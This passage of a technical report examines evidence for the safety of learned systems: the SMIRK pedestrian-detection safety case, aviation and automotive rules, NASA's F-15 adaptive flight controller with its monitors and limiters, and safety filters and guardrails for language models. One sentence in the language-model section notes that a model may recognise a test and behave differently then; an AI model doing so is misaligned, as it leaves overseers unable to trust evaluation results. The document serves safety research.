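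A test of the whole system is the last link between the hazard and the claim that SMIRK avoids ghost braking under the stated conditions. The team ran 13 scenarios with plain shapes in the car's path, then repeated them with slightly different values, and the car never braked for a shape.

The chain is easy to follow, but some of its links are weaker than they look. Subtraction from the published tables shows that at most 1,000 of the images contain a plain shape, and that these images produced 306 of the network's 330 false detections. Without the monitor, the network therefore mistook a shape for a person in roughly a third or more of them. The overall false-detection rate is only 0.21 per cent because nearly all the other images show pedestrians. A limit of 0.1 per cent would still allow 158 false detections, all of which could be shapes. Meeting the requirement is therefore weak evidence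 against ghost braking, and the monitor's perfect record on shapes is much better evidence.

The monitor removed 307 false detections but also rejected 2,762 correct ones, or nine for every false one. The tables show that 2,546 of these correct detections were of the construction worker, probably because he looked unlike the three adults in the training data. If he and the woman appear equally often at close range, as their identical scripted movements suggest, the system missed him in 8 to 9 per cent of images within 50 metres. That is over the 7 per cent limit, although the average for everyone is well under it. Borg and colleagues checked separately that the system met the limit for children, but they did not do the same for him. The car braked in all four simulated scenarios in which he appeared, so he may not be in great danger, but an assessor should ask about the missed detections.

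The car braked in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, but it hit two pedestrians. One ran towards the car from 20 metres away, too close for any brake to stop it in time, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Both runs count as passes because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent.

Borg and colleagues state clearly that SMIRK is for single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The monitor does not work on objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person. The plain shapes also had a simplified radar signal. The simulator contains only what somebody has put there, so neither network has been shown a dog or a poster of a person. The team warns that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Even for this simple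 setting, AMLAS required 34 documents and other items of evidence.

### What the rules ask for

Regulators and standards bodies are also turning to this kind of evidence, though much of their work is unfinished. For aircraft, EASA is drafting rules, and the standards organizations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a specification for cars. The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems in many fields.

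| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main evidence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposal on AI trustworthiness | Proposed in November 2025 | Data, training, tests and monitoring | As much as the situation requires |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Records of development and assurance | Wording not final |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | A safety argument covering data, tests and use | No general duty to explain each output |
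| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, but not yet in application | Technical documentation and declared accuracy | Users must be able to interpret the output |

EASA asks mostly for explanations of what the system is for and how to use it. Users, organizations and authorities should be able to understand its function, limits, assumptions and outputs to a level "fit for the safety and operational context". A pilot with seconds to act on a warning needs a very different explanation than an accident investigator does. EASA also allows one kind of evidence to replace another. If someone fully and independently checks everything an AI tool produces, the tool itself may not need approval.

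Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that EASA planned to follow this proposal with a second in 2026, which would incorporate the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's September paper lists only the first proposal. In June 2026 the agency also proposed a new edition of its technical guidance. According to EASA, this extends to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations with no human present, where there is no pilot to read an explanation.

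The joint aircraft standard has taken longer than planned. The committee began work in 2019 and first published SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which analyzes why existing standards are not enough. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists the end of December as the target. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), which invited comments on a draft, describes the draft as a "process standard".

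ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full ISO standard. It supplements two existing car standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are still dangerous, as is usually the case when a network misreads an image. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a safety argument about the learned component and is similar in scope to AMLAS.

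The AI Act comes closest to requiring explanation. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output and use it properly. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Developers can meet other duties with evidence that involves no explanation. Article 11 requires technical documentation, including design choices, training data and tests. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no figure, and the developer must declare the level in the instructions. A network that nobody can explain from its weights could probably meet all of these duties if its documentation were complete and its users could interpret its output.

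Legislators postponed the dates for these duties in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the duties will apply to listed uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. They apply to aircraft and cars indirectly, through each sector's rules, which is why EASA is writing its own. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay mostly provided extra time and left the Act's demands excessive.

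Only one of the planned EU standards for high-risk systems was ready by October 2026. Developers who follow such a standard can presume they comply with the part of the AI Act it covers. The finished standard deals with quality management, meaning how a company organizes and checks its work, so the earliest official route to compliance relies on process evidence.

### Does a good process mean a safe product?

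The main objection to process evidence is that a team can follow every step and still build something unsafe. DO-178C, the standard for ordinary aircraft software, has a similar limit, since it does not assign a failure rate to software developed to a given level. The link between process and behavior is weaker for a learned model. Training the same network twice from different random starting weights produces two different models with nearly identical records, and these models may score alike on the test data but behave differently elsewhere.

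SMIRK supports the objection, because the team worked carefully and its network still exceeded the limit on false detections, which only a test of the finished network could reveal. Some schemes certify the process itself. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes one from LNE, the French national testing laboratory, as a quality assurance standard for machine-learning processes. Such a certificate is good evidence about a company's working methods, but a buyer would still want test results for the particular model.

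Developers also write most of the records themselves and may leave out what embarrasses them. SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about legal liability that the team removed most of the information about which partner had done what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their study. SMIRK's braking system will only ever run in a simulator, so a manufacturer facing a real lawsuit will probably be more guarded. Independent assessors with access to the original files can reduce the problem, and some companies that build large language models now let outside evaluators check parts of their safety reports.

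Supporters of process evidence can reply that it helps in three ways that testing the product does not do well. First, it exposes gaps before anyone runs a test. When reviewers inspected SMIRK's requirements, they found no requirement for the system to recognize people regardless of size or appearance, and the team added requirements for both. Without the requirement on appearance, the poor result for the construction worker would not count against the system.

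Records also help engineers trace a fault to its source. SMIRK's developers chose the network's detection threshold to limit false detections to 0.1 per cent on their own data, but the rate was 0.42 per cent on the next dataset. The log shows that the only object other than a pedestrian in the first dataset was a cylinder, while the second contained spheres and cones. Too little variety in the training data is therefore an obvious possible cause, and an engineer can identify it without examining the weights. To confirm it, the team would have to add more objects, retrain the network and test it again.

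Third, records can supply evidence for the assumptions behind proofs and statistics. The team's logs may show that the weights in the car are the ones a proof covered, and that a test sample was drawn at random and the developers had not seen it before. Test scores alone cannot establish either fact.

Records sometimes show that a statistical assumption does not hold. SMIRK's scenarios came from a planned grid of speeds, angles and distances, so they are not a random sample of what a driver would meet. Even if the 26 runs without ghost braking had been a random sample, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of ghost braking is below 11 per cent. The records can't improve that figure, but they show that the 158,066 images are too similar to be treated as independent trials.

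This reply shows that proofs and statistics need process evidence, which is a good reason to collect it, but it does not show that process evidence would be enough without them.

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases or process standards reduce accidents. Hawkins and colleagues published the first version of AMLAS before validating it through their planned case studies. SMIRK shows that another team can follow the method, but it has no comparison group or real-world crash data. Coding errors have caused few airline accidents, which is encouraging for aviation's software standards. But airlines also have trained crews, backup systems and thorough accident investigations, so it is hard to know how much the standards contributed.

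Aircraft accidents show two ways the approach can fail. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe. The second kind of failure led to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The flight-control software that pushed the nose down largely did what its designers had specified, but they had allowed it to act on a single sensor, even if that sensor was faulty. Better records of how the programmers met the specification would not have helped, although a more sceptical review of the specification might have.

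An experiment could test whether safety cases help assessors find flaws. Researchers would plant known flaws in a system, give some assessors the full safety case and others only the test results, and count how many flaws each group finds. This would be quicker than comparing accident rates between projects with and without safety cases, which would take many years and involve projects that differ in other ways. SMIRK's public files would be a good place to start, and the flaw involving the construction worker would be the first to look for.

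## What happened when all three were used on one aircraft?

Between 1999 and January 2009, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter to find out whether neural networks could help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft. Engineers on the project, called the Intelligent Flight Control System, designed the networks to keep learning in flight. They and their university partners tried all three families of method, but used different networks for different methods and tested some methods only in a simulator.

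The aircraft had no mechanical links between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, so engineers could simulate damage in software. They could freeze one of the two stabilators, the horizontal tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. They could also make the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the angle of the oncoming air.

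### Two generations with different networks

The project's chief engineer, Bosworth (2009), dates the system's first generation to 1999, the second to 2006 and an improved version of the second to 2008.

The first generation was meant to identify what had changed about the aircraft. Engineers describe an aircraft's behaviour with numbers such as how strongly the nose pitches up for each degree of stabilator movement. One network, trained before flight, supplied these numbers for a healthy aircraft. A separate program estimated their current values from sensor data, and another network learned the difference between the healthy and current values. This learning network, a Dynamic Cell Structure, stores a set of typical data points and moves them as new data arrive. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes a flight demonstration of the estimation program, which included an automatic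 quality check to select the data that a learning network should use.

The second generation makes no diagnosis. A reference model calculates how an aircraft with good handling would respond to the pilot's stick, and a conventional controller moves the surfaces to produce that response. If the aircraft responds differently, a network adds a correction $U_{ad}$ to the controller's commands. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives the rule by which it learns:

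$$U_{ad}=W^{T}B_a,\qquad \dot W=-G\,\big(U_{err}B_a+L\,|U_{err}|\,W\big)$$

Here $B_a$ is the list of inputs, $W$ the weights, and $U_{err}$ a measure of how far the aircraft's response is from the desired one. The number $G$ sets the speed of learning, and $L$ pulls the weights back towards zero so that they don't grow without limit. Learning pauses when the error is below a threshold, which the engineers set at 120 per cent of the errors they saw during fairly aggressive simulated flying with no failure.

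This kind of network is called a sigma-pi network. The version that flew was tiny, with seven weights in its pitch section, each with a known role. Three had the same effect as adjusting settings in the conventional controller, two brought in signals from roll and yaw, one added a constant correction, and one added a response to the angle of attack. An engineer could read the network and see roughly what it was doing at any moment. The F-15 is therefore a poor test of opacity in the strict sense, but a much better test of the difficulty that arises when a system's behaviour changes after testing.

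### Why one verification is not enough

A learning network given the same inputs and starting weights will do the same thing every time. In flight, however, the inputs depend on the damage and on what the pilot does. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, note that the starting point will also vary, because a pilot may switch the system on in mid-air or have to restart it. They argue that engineers have to show that the learning reaches a good answer, does so within a few seconds, and remains stable on the way. The requirements for speed and stability conflict, since a network that learns quickly is more likely to overcorrect and oscillate.

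Learning can also go wrong when the controller works well, because the control surfaces move very little in steady flight. Suppose a program is estimating the effect of a surface that truly produces 2 degrees per second of rotation for each degree it moves. If the surface moves by 1 degree and the sensor reads the rotation up to 0.1 degrees per second too high or too low, the estimate is between 1.9 and 2.1. In steady flight the surface may move by only 0.01 degrees at a time, and the same sensor error then puts the estimate anywhere between −8 and 12. Engineers can stop the learning when errors are small, or add small deliberate movements to keep the data informative, but Jacklin and colleagues consider such fixes very hard to verify by analysis.

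Control theory gives a partial answer. Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that a Lyapunov proof for the second-generation controller guarantees limits on both its weights and its tracking error. Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that such proofs are not enough because they depend on equations for the aircraft, which damage may change, and don't show how fast the system recovers. A pilot close to the ground needs to know that the error will shrink within seconds.

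In *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, Yerramalla (2005) proved that learning settles within a limited time in several types of network, provided the data stay the same. Damage to the aircraft changes the data, so Yerramalla and other researchers at West Virginia University also built monitors that check the learning as it happens.

### Watching the network learn

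Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, tested these monitors on one of the first generation's five learning networks. The monitors measure how well the network's stored points match the incoming data. Suppose a stored point is at 3 when a failure moves the data to 7. If each update moves the point a quarter of the way towards the data, the gap falls from 4 to 3, then to 2.25, and to about 0.2 after ten updates. While the data stay at 7, the gap behaves like a Lyapunov function because it always falls. A sudden rise means the data have changed.

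The real monitors compute four such quantities, which Liu and colleagues call "Lyapunov-like", so an engineer can watch four graphs instead of several dozen. The network has one learning rule for moving its stored points and another for strengthening or weakening the links between them, and the four quantities respond to different aspects of these rules.

Liu and colleagues combined the monitors with a novelty detector, which checks whether the data resemble normal flight. It needs no examples of failures, a great advantage when nobody can list every way an aircraft might break. It finds the smallest sphere, with centre $a$ and radius $R$, that contains all the normal data points $x_i$:

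$$\text{minimize } R^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_i-a\rVert^2\le R^2 \ \text{ for every } i$$

A new point outside the sphere counts as novel. An ordinary sphere would be too crude, though. If an aircraft normally flies fast when it is high and slowly when it is low, a sphere around those data will also include some fast flight at low altitude. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced ordinary distance with a measure of similarity:

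$$K(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/s^2}$$

This equals 1 for identical points and falls towards zero as they move apart. A sphere defined this way corresponds to a curved boundary in the original data, and $s$ controls how closely the boundary follows the data's shape. The detector checks a new point against only the points on the boundary, so the check is quick.

They drew the boundary around 800 data points from 40 seconds of normal flight in an F-15 simulator. Each point combined sensor readings with the differences that the network was learning. They then simulated two failures, each in a ten-second run of 200 points, or frames. Each failure occurred at frame 100.

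| Tool | Left stabilator stuck | Half of right aileron missing |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector | Highest readings after frame 100 | Higher readings still, with many points outside the boundary |
| Learning monitors | Spike at frame 100, near zero about 50 frames later | Spike at frame 100, with a slower return |

Both tools responded immediately, and both reacted more strongly or for longer to the worse failure. But two sudden failures are an easy test, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often either tool would raise a false alarm. A detector trained on 40 seconds of flying could easily flag an unfamiliar but harmless manoeuvre as damage. Yerramalla did measure the trade-off between false alarms and missed problems for the learning monitors.

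A more basic difficulty is deciding what to do after an alarm. Liu and colleagues want the detector to help block unreliable data before they reach the network. A broken sensor and a broken aileron can both produce unfamiliar data, but the network should ignore the data in the first case and learn from them in the second. The learning monitors can't be relied on to distinguish the two cases, because the network could fit a broken sensor's false readings well, and all four graphs would return to zero.

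### How certain are the weights?

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues applied probability to the second-generation network. Their Confidence Tool treats each weight as uncertain and uses Bayesian statistics to update its range of plausible values as data arrive. It then calculates how much the network's output could vary across those ranges.

For example, suppose a network multiplies one input by one weight, estimated from the data as 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the input is 3, the output is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. For a network that sums many weighted inputs, the variance of the output is $B_a^{T}\Sigma B_a$, where $\Sigma$ describes how uncertain the weights are and how their errors are related. The tool displays this uncertainty as an interval around the network's output.

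In the simulation, an F-15 was flying at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75 when a canard failed. The pilot moved the stick one way and then the other, which made the failure apparent and caused the network to adapt. The interval had been narrow in normal flight. It widened substantially at the failure, then narrowed considerably as the pilot made further movements and the network learned from them.

This is how a useful warning signal should behave, but a narrow interval doesn't prove that the output is correct. Learning proceeds by small changes, so it can settle on weights that are better than any similar set but much worse than a very different one. The interval is narrow even then, because the weights hardly vary once they have settled. Jacklin and colleagues list it as a weakness that the tool can't distinguish such a solution from the best one.

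The interval also depends on the statistical model behind it, including its assumptions about sensor noise. Unlike the margins from conformal prediction in the section on sampling, it has no guaranteed success rate. Engineers could estimate how often the interval contains the ideal correction by simulating many different failures, since a single canard failure isn't enough to measure that rate.

Gupta and colleagues also analysed how the simulated aircraft would feel to a pilot. The network made the initial jolt noticeably smaller when the canards moved the wrong way, but barely reduced it when they moved too far in the right direction. The confidence interval alone does not show this difference.

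### Procedures and limits

*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), NASA's process guidance for these networks, goes through each stage of a software project and adds checks for a neural network. Reviewers should confirm that the requirements describe the learning algorithm, the acceptable errors and the rule for ending training. The training data must cover everything that affects performance, which for landing includes speed, altitude and the positions of the flaps and landing gear. Testers should use separate data, and someone should confirm that the weights have not changed when engineers load them into the aircraft.

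The guidance is sensible and resembles later methods such as AMLAS. But it mainly covers the network that engineers trained before flight, which was easier to verify. Mackall and colleagues say the guidance does not comprehensively cover networks that learn in use, because NASA was still researching how to verify them.

Larson and colleagues describe fairly conventional software checks for the improved second-generation system. Each requirement stated what the system "shall" do and had a scripted test, and both the tester and a witness judged the result. To check for translation errors, engineers ran the same example through the original design, the code generated from it, and the flight hardware. The hardware's result never matched exactly because the aircraft's data link carried less precise numbers, so the team had to agree on an acceptable difference. They also simulated failures and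 had pilots fly the system in a simulator. They corrected some faults and left minor ones in place, with procedures to work around them.

The learning network ran on a single computer with no backup. The team mainly feared a "hardover", in which a faulty network suddenly commands a control surface to move to its limit and stay there. The pilots insisted that disconnecting the network must not change vertical acceleration by more than 2 g or sideways acceleration by more than 0.5 g.

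The engineers' first safeguard switched back to the conventional controller when the aircraft exceeded set limits. In simulation, a pitch hardover triggered the safeguard at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the safeguard didn't act because the sideways acceleration never reached the limit.

They kept this safeguard but added a "floating limiter", which acts on the network's command before the aircraft has time to respond. The limiter keeps a window around the command. The command can change at any speed inside the window, which drifts slowly to follow it. A network can therefore make small corrections quickly, or build up a large one gradually to balance a damaged aircraft. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the limiter slows it down and signals the network to stop learning. If the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a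 second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controller takes over. With this limiter, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

With the conventional controller standing behind the network, the arrangement is close to the Simplex design in the section on control theory.

Engineers then checked that a hardover would not break the aircraft. They simulated each planned manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a false command half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. In one case without the limiter, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 per cent of its design limit. The team generally flew only manoeuvres in which the predicted load stayed within 80 per cent of the design limit. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports that the figure had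 been 70 per cent for the 2006 flights.

People on the ground were another safeguard. Starting a test could take 14 switch and button presses, and the team approved only a few of the about 450 possible configurations. The control room authorized each selection before the pilot made it, then confirmed it from the aircraft's data. Screens showed the network's weights as moving graphs, and any limit the aircraft exceeded turned red and stayed red.

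### What the flights showed

The table separates the simulator results from the flight tests.

| Method or system | In simulation | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| Learning monitors and novelty detector | Two sudden failures, first-generation network | None reported by Liu and colleagues |
| Confidence Tool | One canard failure, second-generation network | Probably tested in some form |
| Floating limiter | Hardovers during many manoeuvres | Active as a safeguard |
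| Second-generation controller | Software, hardware and piloted tests | Frozen stabilator and reduced stability |

The entry for the Confidence Tool is uncertain because it is based on a citation. When describing the tool, Jacklin cites a 2006 conference paper whose title mentions in-flight tests of a verification tool on the F-15.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes the tests with a frozen stabilator. Without the network, pulling the stick back in this condition produced more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). They rated the healthy aircraft 2 or 3. On a first attempt with the failure, one pilot rated two parts of the task 6 and 5 and warned of a "real huge" tendency to oscillate.

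On a later day, the same pilot gave the same failure two ratings of 3, still without the network. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes call the later ratings "disappointingly benign". The pilots had learned to compensate, partly by moving the stick diagonally without realizing it. Of the 14 ratings with the failure and no network, eight were already 3 or better, which left little room for the network to help. The team had aimed to improve handling by a whole level, such as from "acceptable" to "satisfactory".

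Switching on the network did not consistently improve the ratings. The pilots generally found pitch control better, but the aircraft became prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. The pilot and the network were both adapting to the same failure. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that the diagonal stick movements may have affected what the network learned by making the aircraft pitch and roll at the same time.

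The network did better when the engineers made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth measured how close the aircraft came to instability by having the pilot move the stick back and forth at increasing speed. The gain margin here is how much weaker the control response could become before the aircraft went unstable. The phase margin is how much extra delay the aircraft could tolerate, in degrees of a cycle. The canard setting is a multiplier, and more negative values mean a worse failure.

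| Canard setting | Tolerable loss of control strength, network off | Network on | Phase margin, network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not flown | 12° | Not flown |

At −1.5, the network more than doubled both margins. This result, from a real aircraft, is the project's best evidence that learning in flight can help. The response also moved closer to the reference model, but not close enough to meet the team's target.

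Bosworth calculated these figures with the weights fixed at their average values from the test, because a stability margin has a clear meaning only for a fixed controller. During the test, the weights did not settle, especially after the larger failures. When the pilot repeated the stick movements at −1.5 without resetting the network, the weights kept changing, and one reached its permitted limit.

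The continued learning brought the aircraft closer to the reference model, but it also made the control response stronger. That reduced the margin against instability at high frequencies and could eventually have set the airframe vibrating. The network had no measurement of this margin and its learning rule was designed only to reduce the error, so it could keep doing that while making the aircraft less safe. Anyone could see this happening in seven readable weights, but that did not prevent it. Bosworth recommends including the stability margin in the learning rule.

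The improved controller NASA flew in 2008 performed significantly better. Larson and colleagues fed the simulator the pilot's recorded movements from a flight in which the left stabilator froze. The simulated aircraft behaved much like the real one, apart from a small difference in the network's yaw command. This supports the team's use of the simulator for safety checks, at least near the conditions they compared.

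### Why NASA could fly it, and what remained unsolved

The decision to fly seems to have depended mostly on containing the network. Larson and colleagues emphasize that any problem would return the aircraft to its conventional controller. The floating limiter, the simulated hardovers and the load calculations supported that claim, and the software tests showed that the parts worked together. The pilots also worked up to the harder tests gradually, within a restricted range of speeds and altitudes. The Lyapunov proof contributed to the design, but the safeguards Larson and colleagues describe act on the network's commands and the aircraft's motion, and don't rely on any measure of how well the network has learned.

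This was enough for a research aircraft with trained test pilots and engineers watching from the ground, but it would not have been enough for an airliner. Jacklin wrote in 2008 that the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive flight controller for civil airspace, except those that switch between settings engineers chose and tested in advance.

Some of the gaps Jacklin lists concern requirements. Engineers can specify how an undamaged aircraft should respond, but it is much harder to specify what is good enough after unforeseen damage. They also have no equivalent of the stability margin for a controller that keeps changing, and simulation cannot cover every combination of conditions.

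Other gaps concern the evidence a regulator would expect. Critical aircraft software often has a second version, written differently, as a check on the first. Two learning controllers might reach the same result in different ways, so a disagreement before they reach it would not show that either was wrong. Engineers also tend to adjust a design in simulation until it works and keep no record of what failed, although certification requires such records. A stability proof that only specialists can follow may not persuade the officials who must approve the aircraft.

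Jacklin sees two ways to make up for the missing proof of reliability. One is to add monitors such as the Confidence Tool, which would themselves need verification. The other is to narrow the controller's job so that engineers can specify and test it properly. Jacklin also suggests that a system the pilot switches on might qualify for a less demanding safety category, and cites a button in some small Cirrus aircraft that levels the wings when a pilot becomes disoriented. That system does not learn, and its makers certified it as part of the autopilot.

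## Do the three kinds of method work for large language models?

Researchers have adapted all three kinds of method to large language models and got some useful results, but none of these results supports a claim as strong as the proofs for small controllers. A large language model takes some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Companies turn such models into agents by connecting them to tools, so that some of the text becomes commands to a web browser or a computer.

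On NASA's F-15, everyone agreed that the aircraft was the plant. With a language model, engineers have to choose the plant, and therefore what counts as its state. The state could be the text so far, the numbers inside the network as it processes that text, or the part of the world an agent acts on, such as a customer's bank balance. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) treats the network as the plant, although on the F-15 the network was part of the controller.

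Requirements are also harder to write for language models. Nobody has a formula for "do no harm", and the same text can be harmless or harmful depending on the reader. A list of household cleaners that give off poisonous gas when mixed helps most readers stay safe, but it could help one of them poison somebody.

A language model may also recognise a test, because its training data usually include a lot of writing about AI testing. The seven weights in the F-15's pitch network held no such information. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results may not reflect its behaviour in ordinary use.

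### Filters that keep text in a safe set

The barrier rule from the section on control theory limits how much of its remaining safety margin a system may use in one step. A filter can apply the same rule to text. Suppose a classifier, which is another trained network, scores the text so far, with zero as the limit and higher scores safer. If the text scores 0.5 and each step may use a fifth of the margin, the filter removes every candidate token that would bring the score below 0.4. The language model then picks from the remaining tokens. CBF-LLM, named after control barrier functions, works roughly this way. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* describes such filters as external controllers, which leave the model's weights unchanged.

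The classifier's task is difficult because it must evaluate unfinished sentences. "The quickest way to kill" could continue with "a frozen computer program" or with something harmful. A strict filter would block both, while a lenient one might act too late to stop the harmful continuation.

Other filters work inside the network. In *BarrierSteer* (2026), the state is the list of numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. A learned classifier marks some combinations of values as unsafe, and the filter makes small corrections to steer the model away from them. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026), Singh, Singh and colleagues adjust the numbers that represent the first token just enough to keep the last token's toxicity score a set distance from the limit. They prove that under certain conditions the score never comes closer to the limit than that.

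Singh and colleagues' proof covers an idealised network in which the text changes continuously as it passes through the layers. It leaves out the rounding and the random choice of tokens in real models. Singh and colleagues write that their guarantees are about this idealised model and the classifier's score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

The method also needs a classifier whose score changes smoothly. Many real classifiers don't meet this requirement, so engineers may have to run the filter on a smooth copy. The original's score will still stay within the limit if the filter leaves enough margin to cover the difference between the two scores. For example, if the filter keeps the copy's score at least 0.3 inside the limit, and the two scores never differ by more than 0.1, the original's score stays at least 0.2 inside.

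Nobody has a similar bound on the difference between the original classifier's score and actual harm. When a learned model defines the safe set, the guarantee is therefore only that the text's score will stay within the limit. How often such text is harmful depends on the classifier's mistakes and on what people ask for. Suppose the classifier misses 2 per cent of harmful replies and never blocks a harmless one. If 100 of 1,000 possible replies are harmful, the filter allows 2 harmful replies and 900 harmless ones, so about one allowed reply in 450 is harmful. If a malicious request makes 950 of the 1,000 replies harmful, the filter allows 19 harmful replies and 50 harmless ones, so more than a quarter of the allowed replies are harmful, even though their scores are all within the limit.

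#### Measuring consequences instead of words

Some failures of an agent are easier to define than harmful text. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail called ReGuard that defines safety by what happens in the world. For a simulated car, the margin $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the customer's budget minus the total in the cart. The guardrail tries to learn the following quantity, where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions:

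$$V=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

$V$ is the smallest margin the system will have if it takes the best available actions from now on. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if it has not happened yet.

Suppose a cart holds $90 of goods, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove two more items before checkout. The two most expensive items cost $25 and $20, so removing both would bring the total to $45. If the agent first removes a $5 item, the total falls, but the lowest total it can then reach is $60. A guardrail that judges one action at a time would probably approve the $5 removal, whereas one that had learned $V$ correctly would reject it and remove an expensive item instead.

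Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model in a simulator to estimate $V$ after each possible action. When the estimate for the agent's proposed action is negative, ReGuard replaces that action with the one that has the best estimate. This is close to the Simplex arrangement, except that the monitor and the fallback are both learned. ReGuard works without access to the agent's weights.

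The table shows how well several systems steered the simulated car when each was in control the whole time, with only a written description of the scene unless stated otherwise:

| System choosing the steering | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail given the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on another model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
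| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did much better than general-purpose models many times its size, although those models date from 2025 or earlier and were not trained on the task. On the shopping task, ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, so a specialized guardrail may add little where a general-purpose model already does well.

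ReGuard again produced the most successful drives when it safeguarded three other models. Another guardrail, which simply stopped the agent, had fewer failures, but only because the simulation let it freeze the car just before a crash. A real car at speed can't stop instantly, which supports Pandya and colleagues' argument that refusing to act is not always safe.

In another experiment, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by a language model. Failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. When the driver ignored advice that did not sound urgent, they fell only from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent, even though the researchers gave ReGuard the correct action to recommend.

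ReGuard's main weakness is that it overestimates what its own fallback can recover from. It recognised as unsafe only 56 per cent of the actions from which the fallback could not recover, and would have allowed the rest. Engineers based the Simplex monitor for the laboratory pendulum on equations, but ReGuard has only a learned estimate with no sound bound, so the evidence for it has to come from testing. It also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, which many kinds of agent lack, according to Pandya and colleagues. For now, this approach looks most promising for agents whose failures a program can measure, such as overspending or deleting protected files.

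### Estimating failures too rare to see

A model that answers a billion requests a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in ten million will give about 100 dangerous answers a day. By the zero-failure bound, a tester would need 30 million answers, none of them dangerous, to rule out that rate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate such rates from far fewer runs. For three small language models, with one, two and four layers, they asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most likely output. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true rates, and selected tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would rarely produce any of these tokens.

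Two of their methods use importance sampling, the technique applied to a car's speed sensor in the section on sampling. One of these starts with a random input and changes it one token at a time. It uses the model's weights to calculate which replacements would make the target token more likely, tries those more often, and then corrects the estimate for this bias.

Importance sampling gives no useful answer if the search never finds an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to extrapolate from numbers inside the model. In their main method, they split each sample's numbers from just before the output into two parts and assumed that these vary independently. They could then combine every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

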